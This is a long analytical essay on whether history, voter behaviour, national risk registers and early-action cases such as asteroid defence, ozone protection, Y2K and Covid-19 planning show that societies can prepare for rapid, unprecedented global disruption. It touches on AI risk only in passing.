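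The data are also very thin. Hanson had only two population estimates for the nearly two million years before 10,000 BC. Nobody measured economic output before the last century or two, so the older output figures are population estimates converted on the assumption that most people lived near subsistence. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller doubted that with data this bad "fancy math gives us more insight than hand-wavy verbal debate". Even so, the world economy's growth rate has changed more than once, and each change was spread over many generations.

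### Whether repeated shocks made populations stronger

If people get better at surviving disruption with practice, even distant or local disasters might prepare them for a larger one. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in 16 regions over 30,000 years. The researchers used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from archaeological sites in each period as a rough index of population, because larger populations leave behind more hearths, seeds and bones. They fitted a growth curve to each region and found 154 downturns, where the index fell clearly below the curve.

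They gave each downturn two scores. If *b* is the index at the start of the downturn, *x* is its lowest point and *e* is its value at the end, then

resistance = 1 − 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b*| + |*b* − *x*|)

resilience = 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b* − *x*| + |*b* − *e*|) − 1

Suppose the index starts at 100, falls to 60 and ends at 90. Its resistance is 0.43, where 1 means no fall. Its resilience is 0.6, where 1 means a full recovery and 0 means no recovery.

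The median downturn lasted 98 years. Activity fell by more than half in about a third of downturns, and in 40 percent it had returned to at least 90 percent of its old level by the end of the downturn. Riris and colleagues tested several factors, including land use and the type of disturbance, but only the frequency of downturns remained in their final models. Higher frequency was associated with greater resistance and resilience, and the effect on resistance was stronger. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than populations that foraged at sea or lived from a mixture of sources. The researchers suggest that survivors may have learned more about their landscape, strengthened their ties with neighbours and passed on the practices that worked.

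The measure of frequency weakens this result. It divides each downturn's place in its region's sequence by how long that downturn lasted. A region's tenth downturn therefore scores 200 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years but only 20 if it lasted 500, although the region had been through the same number of earlier downturns in either case. Short downturns count as more frequent, and they are probably also shallower because the population has less time to fall. Some of the association may come from this arithmetic rather than from anything people learned.

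The radiocarbon evidence has other limits. Riris and colleagues left out downturns of ten years or less, which are often statistical noise, but this also removes any shock on the timescale of a rapid disruption. They had no clear cause for 65 of the 154 downturns they studied. The dates also show that people were active in a place, but not which people, so a region would count as recovered even if conquerors had replaced its population. The Americas, where about a billion people now live, would count as fully recovered. The researchers cite the depopulation of the Americas as a decline that took centuries, which is true of the hemisphere as a whole, but the Aztec state fell in about two years.

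Connecting a downturn to its cause is harder still. Philip Riris had himself written about this problem in *Sparse radiocarbon data confound culture-climate links in late pre-columbian amazonia*. Plunkett and Swindles (2022) point out in *Bucking the trend* that researchers tend to connect a change in climate with a change in society because the two seem to coincide, even though environmental records are often too coarse to match with historical events. At the remote upland site they studied in the north of Ireland, people stayed through the climate swings of the last thousand years.

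Even if the finding were secure, it would be only mildly reassuring, because it does not show that surviving droughts would have prepared anyone for a different kind of shock, such as smallpox. Farmers who had survived five droughts would presumably cope better with a sixth, but this is an example of Bostrom's reactive approach, which works only when the shocks are survivable and somewhat alike.

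### What separated reform from collapse

Written records allow a closer look at what people did in a crisis. Seshat is a databank that describes past societies in standard categories so that researchers can compare them. Its crisis database, CrisisDB, covers 168 cases from prehistory to the industrial era. According to FJehn, the team consulted historians and the literature, found about 250 periods of rising unrest, failing institutions or political instability, and kept the 168 with enough data. For each, they recorded events such as civil war, epidemic or the murder of a ruler, and the reforms that followed.

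Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) concluded in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* that there is no typical crisis. Crisis outcomes did not tend to occur together, and an earlier version of the study found that a society's territorial size, religion, administrative size and era largely failed to predict them. FJehn reports from that version that the median crisis lasted 22 years, about half involved some kind of civil war and only around 5 percent ended in some form of collapse. Severe crises led to no more reform than mild ones, so societies do not reliably change after a disaster.

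Reform followed in 65 percent of the cases with a revolution and in 23 percent of those without one. Part of that gap may come from the definitions, because the database defines a revolution as an attempt to overthrow a government and create new political institutions, and counts constitutional change as reform.

In *Crises Averted*, Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) examined four societies that came through serious unrest without disaster: the early Roman Republic (494–287 BC), England from 1819 to 1838, Russia under Tsar Alexander II in the mid-nineteenth century, and the United States from 1914 to 1939. In each case, powerful people gave up some wealth or privilege, and the state had enough authority to carry out broad reforms.

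In 494 BC, ordinary Roman citizens occupied a hill outside the city to protest against their debts, rents and military service. Over the next two centuries, the ruling families, who needed ordinary citizens as soldiers, redistributed land, forgave debts, abolished debt bondage and accepted tribunes who spoke for the common people. In the United States, the banker J. P. Morgan encouraged President Theodore Roosevelt to seek a compromise in the coal strike of 1902, and the federal government later protected unions and introduced old-age pensions.

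Russia's reforms were less successful. Alexander abolished serfdom, but to win over the nobles, he made the freed serfs pay their former owners. Many ended up with less or worse land than before. Revolutionaries killed Alexander in 1881, and his dynasty fell in 1917. Hoyer and colleagues acknowledge that Russia may have delayed its crisis instead of averting it.

They also acknowledge that conquest may help explain all four cases. Each state had recently expanded by force, which gave it more resources to fund reform, and Rome and England could send surplus people abroad. The United States acquired much of its land by violently removing indigenous nations, so its stability depended partly on a catastrophe for them. A global disruption would leave no new territory to settle and less time than the 207 years Rome's reforms took.

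The four cases cannot show that concessions by the rich made the difference, because the researchers chose them for their mild outcomes. Rulers elsewhere may have made similar concessions and fallen anyway. Hoyer and colleagues say that general conclusions require a large, systematic sample. Such a sample would still depend on how historians define a crisis. Coding an event as a "civil war" also leaves out how much warning people had, how long they took to react and whether a different decision would have helped.

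### The cases that are missing

Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) examined Easter Island, the Maya, the Viking settlements and other societies that apparently ruined themselves by using up their resources, and argued that the failure to respond to environmental problems mattered most. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2005) objected that Diamond's sample consisted mainly of collapses. Finding that nine out of ten collapsed societies had cut down their forests would not show that deforestation caused collapse if nine out of ten surviving societies had cut theirs down too.

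Wiener acknowledged that Diamond discussed some successes, but thought there were too few to test which factors mattered. He pointed to research showing that communities often develop rules that prevent overuse. He also noted that Diamond mostly studied islands, which may be poor models for countries that trade with each other. They might be better models for the Earth as a whole, which has no neighbours to trade with.

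A wider search of the archives could correct that kind of bias, but it could never turn up a catastrophe that killed everyone. Suppose such a disaster has the same chance of happening each century. If that chance is 1 percent, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving ten centuries; if it is 50 percent, about 0.1 percent. In either case, anyone alive to check the record will find no such disaster. Philosophers disagree about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence for the lower risk. Evidence that does not depend on human survival avoids this problem. Craters on the Moon, for example, form at the same rate whether or not people survive on Earth, so they can be used to estimate how often large objects strike.

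A milder version of this bias affects smaller catastrophes, so histories of disruption probably overrepresent people who coped. Most of what historians know about the Taíno in 1492 comes from Spaniards. Mead could describe how well the Manus had adapted because they were still there when she went back.

### How close the past comes

Each of the four measures has a precedent separately. War, influenza and depression disrupted the lives of a very large share of humanity between 1914 and 1945, and their reach was close to global. The Soviet Union, a superpower, collapsed within a few years. The arrival in the Americas of unknown people carrying unknown diseases was about as novel as an event can be.

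No known case combines all four on a world scale. The years from 1914 to 1945 come closest, but events then moved more slowly than the changes MacAskill and Moorhouse fear, and the United States emerged with its factories intact and could help Europe rebuild. It is also hard to predict from those years where a disruption will lead. Roman Krznaric, in *The disruption nexus*, notes that the Great Depression may have contributed both to the welfare states of Scandinavia and to fascism in Germany and Italy.

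Within a single society, the Aztec and Inca conquests combine all four, since they were fast, affected every part of the society and had no precedent for the people conquered. The result was terrible, but much of the harm came from diseases to which people had no immunity and from conquerors who wanted their land and labour. A different disruption might involve neither, so the conquests don't show how it would turn out. The Manus also changed very quickly, and by Mead's account they did well.

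Cowen is right that people lack experience of rapid global disruption as a whole, though some living people have more relevant experience than he acknowledges. History gives Narayanan and Kapoor good reason to expect slow economic change, but it includes no test of how institutions would cope if the change were fast.

Better evidence could change this assessment. The most useful evidence would be a sample of sudden shocks, chosen without regard to their outcomes, with dates for the first warning and the first effective response. If societies with long experience of one kind of disaster also coped better with a completely different kind, practice on familiar emergencies would be much better preparation than the present evidence suggests. If faster shocks did more damage than slower ones of the same size, even in rich and well-governed societies, the case for acting early would be stronger.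 A single well-documented case of a large society that changed within ten years and kept its institutions working, with no model to copy and no outside help, would be the nearest thing yet to a reassuring precedent.

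## Whether governments prepare for what they have never experienced

A government preparing for rapid global disruption that has no close precedent must act on forecasts and arguments instead of memory. Many governments spend too little on preparing even for disasters that return every few years. But some have acted well ahead of a danger. NASA, for example, crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid to find out whether it could deflect a dangerous one.

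### The tragedy of the uncommons

In a "tragedy of the commons", people ruin something they share because each of them gains by using more of it. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner £100 but costs every herder £20 in lost grazing. The owner gains £80 even though the group as a whole loses £100, so the herders keep adding cows until the grass is gone.

Real villages have often escaped this outcome because they could watch the grass get worse and try different rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described the Swiss village of Törbel, which by 1517 had forbidden anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. If a rule like that is too strict or too lax, the village finds out within a few years and can change it.

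*The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that rare catastrophes are a different problem from more frequent ones because societies get no practice in dealing with them. It gives three main reasons why societies neglect them.

- **Unavailability.** People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall a catastrophe that has never happened.
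- **Mass numbing.** Concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. People may give generously to save one named child and feel little more about a million deaths than about a thousand.
- **Underdeterrence.** The threat of punishment works badly when the harm could be larger than the culprit's wealth, or could destroy the courts. A company worth $1 billion that runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage imposes an average loss of $10 billion on the world, but its owners stand to lose only $10 million on average.

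The journalist Bryan Walsh, quoted in Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019), thinks people "privilege emotional memories over hard numbers", and they have no emotional memories of human extinction.

The public tends to worry more than experts do about vivid, familiar dangers such as plane crashes. If Wiener is right, the reverse is true of rare catastrophes, so a government that follows public opinion will do too little about them.

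Wiener also thinks the best reason for acting early is that nobody will get to learn from the first mistake. He thinks people are often wrong to appeal to uncertainty instead, because many uncertain risks are small and recurrent, and a government can safely wait for better data on those. His reason resembles Bostrom's argument about existential risks and Wildavsky's exception for errors from which people could not recover. But Wiener warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can raise the risk of another, so governments still have to compare the two risks.

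### What voters reward

Elections could correct official neglect if voters rewarded politicians for preparing. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters in the United States do so. They combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in more than 3,000 counties. Relief spending covers needs after a disaster, such as compensation for ruined crops, while preparedness spending pays for measures taken beforehand, such as flood defences and training. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

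Healy and Malhotra compared each county's results across elections and allowed for national swings, so a county's habit of voting for one party could not produce a false result. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. That is roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris.

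The neglected spending was apparently worth a lot. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles went with a 0.105 percent fall in damage during the next cycle. Since preparedness over two cycles cost about $670 million and damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, an extra $6.7 million prevented about $49.4 million in losses, or $7.37 for each dollar. Flood defences go on working after that, though they wear out and later benefits count for less. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4 percent annual interest and 6 percent annual wear, which come to 17 and 26 percent over four years. The total value of a dollar is then

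$7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

The estimate is imprecise. The standard error that Healy and Malhotra report implies a 95 percent range of roughly $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average over projects that officials chose to fund, and further projects would probably do less good. Even so, a return of $3 per dollar would justify more spending.

Short memories do not fully explain the result. Voters responded about as much to relief over three years as to relief in the last year before an election. They also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, for which the incumbent could easily have claimed credit.

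*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) suggests that voters want preparation but don't hear about it. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the opposite. Majorities of Trump voters and of people who distrusted the government also put prevention first. A second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, gave similar results.

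Gilens and colleagues also asked people to judge imaginary governors running for re-election. They told respondents that a governor who spent more on prevention or relief had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Extra spending on prevention raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for extra spending on relief.

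People can favour prevention in a survey without having to pay for it, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which state legislators asked voters to approve disaster preparedness measures. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all referendums that legislators put to voters. With so few cases, the difference is less than one referendum, but the results still count against the idea that voters dislike paying for preparation. Voters also learn about the proposal from the referendum itself, whereas in a presidential election they have to find out for themselves what the government spent on levees.

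These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's if most voters never learn what an incumbent did to prepare. Politicians may also misjudge voters. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise a new flood barrier.

Experience of disasters seems to make less difference to support for preparedness than one might expect. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans and asked them to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. People affected by a disaster did not give systematically more to preparedness, whether their exposure was self-reported or taken from records of where disasters had struck. Patient people did give more. In separate experiments, information about what preparedness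 costs and how well it works also changed support for it.

This complicates Wiener's explanation, because personal experience should make a danger easier to recall, but it does not refute it, since even Americans who have never been in a hurricane have seen many on television. Large disasters can also change opinion briefly. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents ranked repairing the levees and pumps among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two polls asked different questions, so the true drop was probably smaller.

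Governments could spend too little on prevention even if voters wanted it, knew about it and reasoned perfectly. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model in which voters know that incumbents underspend on prevention and still re-elect them at very high rates. This happens because voters don't know politicians' motives. A mayor who proposes an expensive flood barrier may want to protect the town or to give contracts to friends, and a flood may not test the barrier for decades.

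As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 percent of mayors are corrupt, and 60 percent of corrupt mayors but only 10 percent of honest ones would propose the barrier. Then 12 percent of all mayors are corrupt and would propose it, and 8 percent are honest and would propose it. A voter who hears the proposal should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the mayor is corrupt from 20 percent to 60 percent. As a result, even voters who would benefit from the barrier may vote against anyone who proposes it, and honest mayors learn not to propose it.

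Respondents in Gilens and colleagues' survey rated the danger of corruption as only a fair to good reason for preferring relief, and rated several other reasons higher. Lack of publicity is probably a bigger obstacle than suspicion of corruption, at least for ordinary disasters.

All this evidence concerns dangers that voters already know. Malhotra, writing for Good Authority, used the 2009 results to help explain why the United States was so poorly equipped for a pandemic. That is plausible, but he was extrapolating from floods and storms. Preparation for something that has never happened should be even harder for voters to reward, because there may be no later disaster in which they can see which preparations worked.

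### How a risk register can leave out the unprecedented

Officials could in principle prepare without pressure from voters, and many countries keep a list of national risks to help them do so. The United Kingdom has a classified National Security Risk Assessment and a public version called the National Risk Register. Departments propose risks, estimate how likely and harmful each one is, and use the results to decide what to plan for.

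Critics have objected that the assessment leaves out anything more than two years away or below a certain probability. An older description of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), largely supports this objection. To be included, an event had to have a "credible possibility" of happening within two years. For accidents and natural hazards, that generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For attacks, it was enough to show that someone had the intent and ability to carry one out and that the country was vulnerable.

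Officials could also leave out a risk because they lacked the evidence to assess it. That is reasonable for a single vague proposal, but it tends to exclude new kinds of danger, which usually have the least evidence. The government kept the omitted proposals on a list for later review.

A minimum probability can also exclude risks with a large expected loss. An event with a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of killing all 69 million people in the UK would cause about 345 deaths a year on average, while a disaster with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 10,000 would cause 100. The old rule excluded the first event and included the second. The rule has a practical defence, because nobody can estimate such small probabilities well and emergency planners may have nothing useful to do about the event, though other officials might be able to prevent it.

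The UK Government (2023) has since extended the period to five years for risks that nobody causes deliberately, and moved long-term risks into a separate assessment. The current register dates from July 2026. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials still assess attacks over two years because such threats can change quickly. Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after officials remove "highly unlikely extremes".

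The register can now include some unfamiliar dangers. One entry is "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen not yet identified. The government gives it a 5 to 25 percent chance within five years and assumes that up to half the population would fall ill. But pandemics have happened many times, so officials know roughly what disease X would do to hospitals and workplaces, even without knowing the pathogen. The government also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services. This general capacity could help with an event that is not on the register.

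Fast technological change fits the scheme badly. The guide divides risks into acute ones, which are separate events such as a flood, and chronic ones, which "gradually erode" the economy, security or way of life over many years. It lists the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, but an acceleration like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would be neither a single event nor gradual. Officials must also show how chronic risks could worsen acute events, for example how AI could make cyberattacks faster, but this means the register covers AI mostly as something that worsens dangers planners already know.

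In early 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk. He also pointed to a separate AI risk register kept by the government's science and technology department, and to the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 medium- and long-term risks. British risk assessment therefore covers AI, but largely outside the process that produces emergency plans.

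Five years may also be too short for dangers that take longer to prepare for. Suppose a new danger will first become possible in eight years, and a defence against it takes seven years to build. Work has to start within a year, but under a five-year rule the danger would not qualify for the register until three years from now. The separate analysis of long-term risks could close this gap, but only if it leads departments to spend money as well as describe the danger.

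### Four attempts to act early

Governments and scientists have sometimes acted before a danger did most, or any, of its harm. The table gives four well-known cases. The costs are rough and cover different things, so they don't show which effort was the best value.

| Case | Early warning | Main action | Approximate cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid defence | 1980, when scientists proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs | Systematic search from 1998, deflection test in 2022 | $325 million for the test | Astronomers found over 90 percent of the largest nearby asteroids, and the test worked |
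| Ozone layer | 1974 | US aerosol ban in 1978, Montreal Protocol in 1987 | $235 billion worldwide from 1987 to 2060, by a 1997 estimate | Countries phased out nearly 99 percent of the banned substances |
| Year 2000 repairs | 1971 | Repairs, mostly from 1995 to 1999 | $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide | Few serious failures, with a dispute over how many repairs were necessary |
| Nuclear weapons | 1933 | Attempts at secrecy from 1934, appeal to President Roosevelt in 1939 | $6,000 for the first US government research, about $2 billion for the bomb project | Secrecy came late, and the United States built the bomb |

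An asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in half a million years, well below the old British threshold. In 1998, after pressure from Congress, NASA set a goal of finding 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids of at least that size within ten years. It reached that goal around 2010. None of the asteroids it found is on course to hit Earth in the next century, so the search greatly reduced the estimated danger even though no asteroid had been deflected. NASA's whole budget for finding such objects was only about $4 million in 2009.

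In September 2022, in a deflection test called DART, NASA crashed a spacecraft of less than 600 kilograms into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. NASA would have counted a 73-second change in Dimorphos's orbital period as a success. The actual change was about 33 minutes, partly because the debris that flew off gave the asteroid an extra push.

The impact changed the asteroid's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres per second. That adds up to 85 kilometres after one year, which is tiny compared with the Earth's width, and about 850 kilometres after ten years, or more if the orbit magnifies the change. Deflection therefore depends on finding the asteroid early, and progress on that has been slower. A 2005 law required NASA to find 90 percent of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by then astronomers had found fewer than half.

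Asteroid defence also had more precedent than it might seem. Nobody has lived through a large impact, but governments could learn from the craters scientists study and from the comet fragments that people watched hit Jupiter in July 1994, which left marks as large as the Earth.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. Ozone shields living things from ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, although nobody had yet detected serious damage. This is perhaps the clearest case of a government restricting a profitable product based on a theory. The ban was easier because cheap alternatives, such as pump sprays, were already on sale.

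International action took longer. In May 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had thinned dramatically each spring. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Its negotiators acted after this alarming observation but before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. As the evidence improved and substitutes appeared, governments tightened the treaty, and rich countries agreed to end CFC production by 1996. They also created a fund to help poorer countries comply.

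A NASA-led simulation in 2009 estimated that without controls on ozone-depleting chemicals, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Scientists now expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. A 1997 study for the Canadian government put the benefits of the controls at $459 billion, almost twice their cost, not counting lives saved.

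The Year 2000 problem arose because many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year to save memory. In 2000, such a program might calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 0 − 65, or minus 65. The programmer Bob Bemer published a warning in 1971, but most organisations waited until the second half of the 1990s to begin repairs. The US government spent about $8.5 billion repairing its own systems.

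When the date arrived, little went wrong. There were no widespread failures of power, banking or air travel. A ground system that processed pictures from US spy satellites failed for several days. In Sheffield, England, a date error led a hospital computer to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

People still disagree about why the Y2K bug did so little damage. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the preparation was unnecessary, since countries, schools and small firms that had done little also had few problems. If the danger had been as great as consultants claimed, they should have suffered much more than those that had prepared. The computer scientist Martyn Thomas and others reply that engineers found and fixed many faults that would have caused serious failures. Those who started late also benefited from software that suppliers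 had already corrected, and often depended less on old programs.

Quiggin's comparison is good evidence that many organisations spent too much, especially on minor systems that they could have fixed after a failure. It is weaker evidence about large banks and electricity companies, because few of them left their systems unrepaired. The dispute also shows why voters seldom reward prevention. When prevention works, people see no disaster and may reasonably doubt that one was coming.

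The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. He patented the idea in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After scientists discovered in late 1938 that uranium atoms could split, he asked other physicists to stop publishing results that could help Germany build a bomb. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway in the spring of 1939.

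Secrecy became more common in 1940 and may have slowed the German nuclear project. Fermi and Szilárd had found that very pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction, and Fermi withheld the measurements. German physicists tested less pure graphite, concluded that graphite would not work, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the project, which had many other problems.

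Szilárd also drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The government set up a committee that October and at first provided $6,000. The project that eventually followed finished far ahead of Germany only because Germany never came close to building a bomb. In July 1945, Szilárd organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but it failed to prevent the bomb's use.

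Szilárd foresaw the danger and persuaded a government to act on it. But this precaution against a German bomb helped create the weapons people have feared ever since, which is the kind of trade-off Wiener warns about.

### What the successes have in common

The asteroid, ozone and computer efforts shared several advantages. People could measure the threat by tracking orbits, sampling the air or testing a program with a later date. They knew of a remedy, or at least where to look for one, and they could put some limit on the cost. For asteroids and ozone, a few organisations could do most of the work. NASA led the asteroid search, and a single company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs.

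Whether each actor gains by acting seems to matter more than how many actors there are. Millions of organisations had to check their computers before 2000, but a bank that repaired its own programs protected itself even if its competitors did nothing. Very few laboratories could study nuclear fission in early 1939, yet Szilárd's plan to keep the results secret failed because one group decided to publish. The plan needed every laboratory to cooperate, and each could gain credit by publishing first.

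These advantages do not guarantee action either. Experts understood the flood danger in New Orleans, engineers knew how to build levees, and the federal government could afford them. Healy and Malhotra recount that the government began a project to improve the city's defences after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and Katrina struck in 2005. A list of only successes would have left out this failure, just as Diamond's list of collapses left out societies that survived. Four cases and one failure are too few to show how much each advantage contributes.

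Fast technological change lacks most of these advantages. Researchers can measure how AI systems perform on tests, as METR does, but these tests don't measure how close the world is to a disaster. No known remedy for an AI system with unintended aims is as dependable as pushing an asteroid. The harm from slowing a useful technology is hard to limit, because it includes delayed discoveries and any advantage that a rival gains. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, which favours early action, but the incentives look more like those of nuclear physics in 1939 than those of computer repairs, because a company that holds back may protect nobody if another goes ahead.

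Rapid change makes preparation harder. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol, and 42 between the theory that an asteroid impact killed off the dinosaurs and the DART test. If technology advanced ten times as fast, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century, thirteen years of change would take about sixteen months. A treaty that still took thirteen years would arrive after the technology it was meant to govern had changed several times.

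Some parts of the problem are more manageable than the whole. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders against the genetic sequences of known dangerous viruses. The threat is fairly specific, the remedy exists and each check costs little. Governments would probably do better to look for such parts than to wait until they agree on how likely rapid disruption is in general. Screening misses anything not on the list of known dangers, so it cannot replace general preparedness.

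At least one case shows that people can agree to precautions early, without knowing how likely harm is. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results might be dangerous. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976. No disaster followed, and the rules became looser as scientists gained experience. But only a few laboratories could do the work, the pause was short and scientists led the effort, so the case does not show that a government would impose precautions on a large industry that objected.

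More convincing evidence would be a government that spent heavily, year after year, to guard against a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, while experts still disagreed about how likely it was and how best to address it. The effort would also have to outlast a change of ruling party, since enthusiasm after a scare often fades. To count as a success, it would need to leave some sign that it had worked, such as unprotected places faring worse. If the only result were a quiet decade, people would argue about whether the effort had made a difference, as they still do about preparations for the year 2000 computer bug.

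Researchers could test the voters' part sooner. Federal agencies already pay for flood defences that few people notice. If they publicised this work in randomly chosen counties and the governing party then did better there than elsewhere, that would show that lack of information is the main obstacle and that politicians would have a reason to prepare. Limited evidence comes from Project Impact, a programme that gave 57 American communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million in the late 1990s and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties between 1996 and 2000 than in others. The government had not chosen the communities at random, so something other than the programme may explain the difference.

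## Whether plans help when the event differs from them: Covid-19

Covid-19 is the best recent test of whether preparation helps, because it was fast and global and many governments had pandemic plans ready. By early April 2020, about three months after doctors in Wuhan noticed an unfamiliar pneumonia, governments had told roughly half of humanity to stay at home. The pandemic caused 28 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) and pushed at least 70 million people into poverty, according to *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* (Cullinan, 2026). It was the closest thing to rapid global disruption that most living people have seen, although most changes to daily life faded within two or three years.

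Most of the plans were for influenza. Britain's plan is especially well documented because a public inquiry led by the retired judge Heather Hallett could compel officials to hand over documents and testify under oath.

### Britain's plan for influenza

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the United Kingdom was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, concluded that it had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Officials assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 percent of those would die, which in a country of 67 million means up to 837,500 deaths. They aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. They thought the virus would be almost certainly impossible to contain, so they planned to treat the sick and encourage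 healthy people to carry on as normal.

Officials did consider other new diseases, but only small outbreaks of them. In the 2019 risk assessment, the worst case was 820,000 deaths for pandemic influenza and 200 deaths for any other emerging infection. They based the lower figure on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread in 2002 and 2003 and died out before it became a pandemic. They expected contact tracing to control a disease of that kind, so they never prepared to trace contacts on a national scale.

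Covid-19 fell between the two scenarios. It spread as widely as pandemic influenza, but officials had planned to use tracing, quarantine and border screening only for small outbreaks. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that planners also did not anticipate how much people without symptoms would spread the disease. Isolating only those who felt ill could not stop it. The Treasury had no plan for an economy in which most people stayed at home, and it devised its support schemes during the crisis.

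The health secretary, Matt Hancock, called the 2011 strategy "woefully inadequate", and ministers dropped it almost at once. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that lockdown was "an ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time".

Hallett rejects some witnesses' description of the pandemic as a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, because SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could infect and kill people. British officials had rehearsed a MERS outbreak in 2016. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, gave a better defence. She said that her staff lacked the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic, and that the system relied on adapting existing capabilities to whatever happened. Experts across the West also ranked influenza as the greatest threat, and Hallett accepts that it still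 is.

But the strategy would probably have served the country badly in a severe influenza pandemic too, because its planners had treated hundreds of thousands of deaths as something to manage and had hardly considered how to prevent them. Hancock thought this neglect of prevention was a much bigger mistake than choosing the wrong virus. He is convincing on this point, though he had been in charge of the strategy for the 18 months before the pandemic.

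Some of the preparation for influenza helped against Covid-19. Officials had drafted a bill giving ministers emergency powers in an influenza pandemic, and they used it as the basis for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in less than a week in March 2020. Hospitals drew on a stockpile of masks and gloves bought for influenza, although it lacked the gowns that staff also needed. The bill and the stockpile were useful because they did not depend much on which virus caused the pandemic.

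Experience of a similar disease seems to have been more useful than a detailed plan for a different one. After MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the government gave its regulators power to approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and they approved the first Covid-19 test on 4 February 2020. Hancock told the inquiry he had "no idea" why British planners had not studied the countries that SARS had hit. Yet New Zealand did well without such experience. It too had an influenza plan, but its government set the plan aside, locked the country down in late March with about 200 known cases, and kept the virus almost entirely out until the second half of 2021. Few countries are remote enough to have copied this, but it shows that a government with the wrong plan can still improvise successfully if it acts early.

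### What an earlier lockdown would have saved

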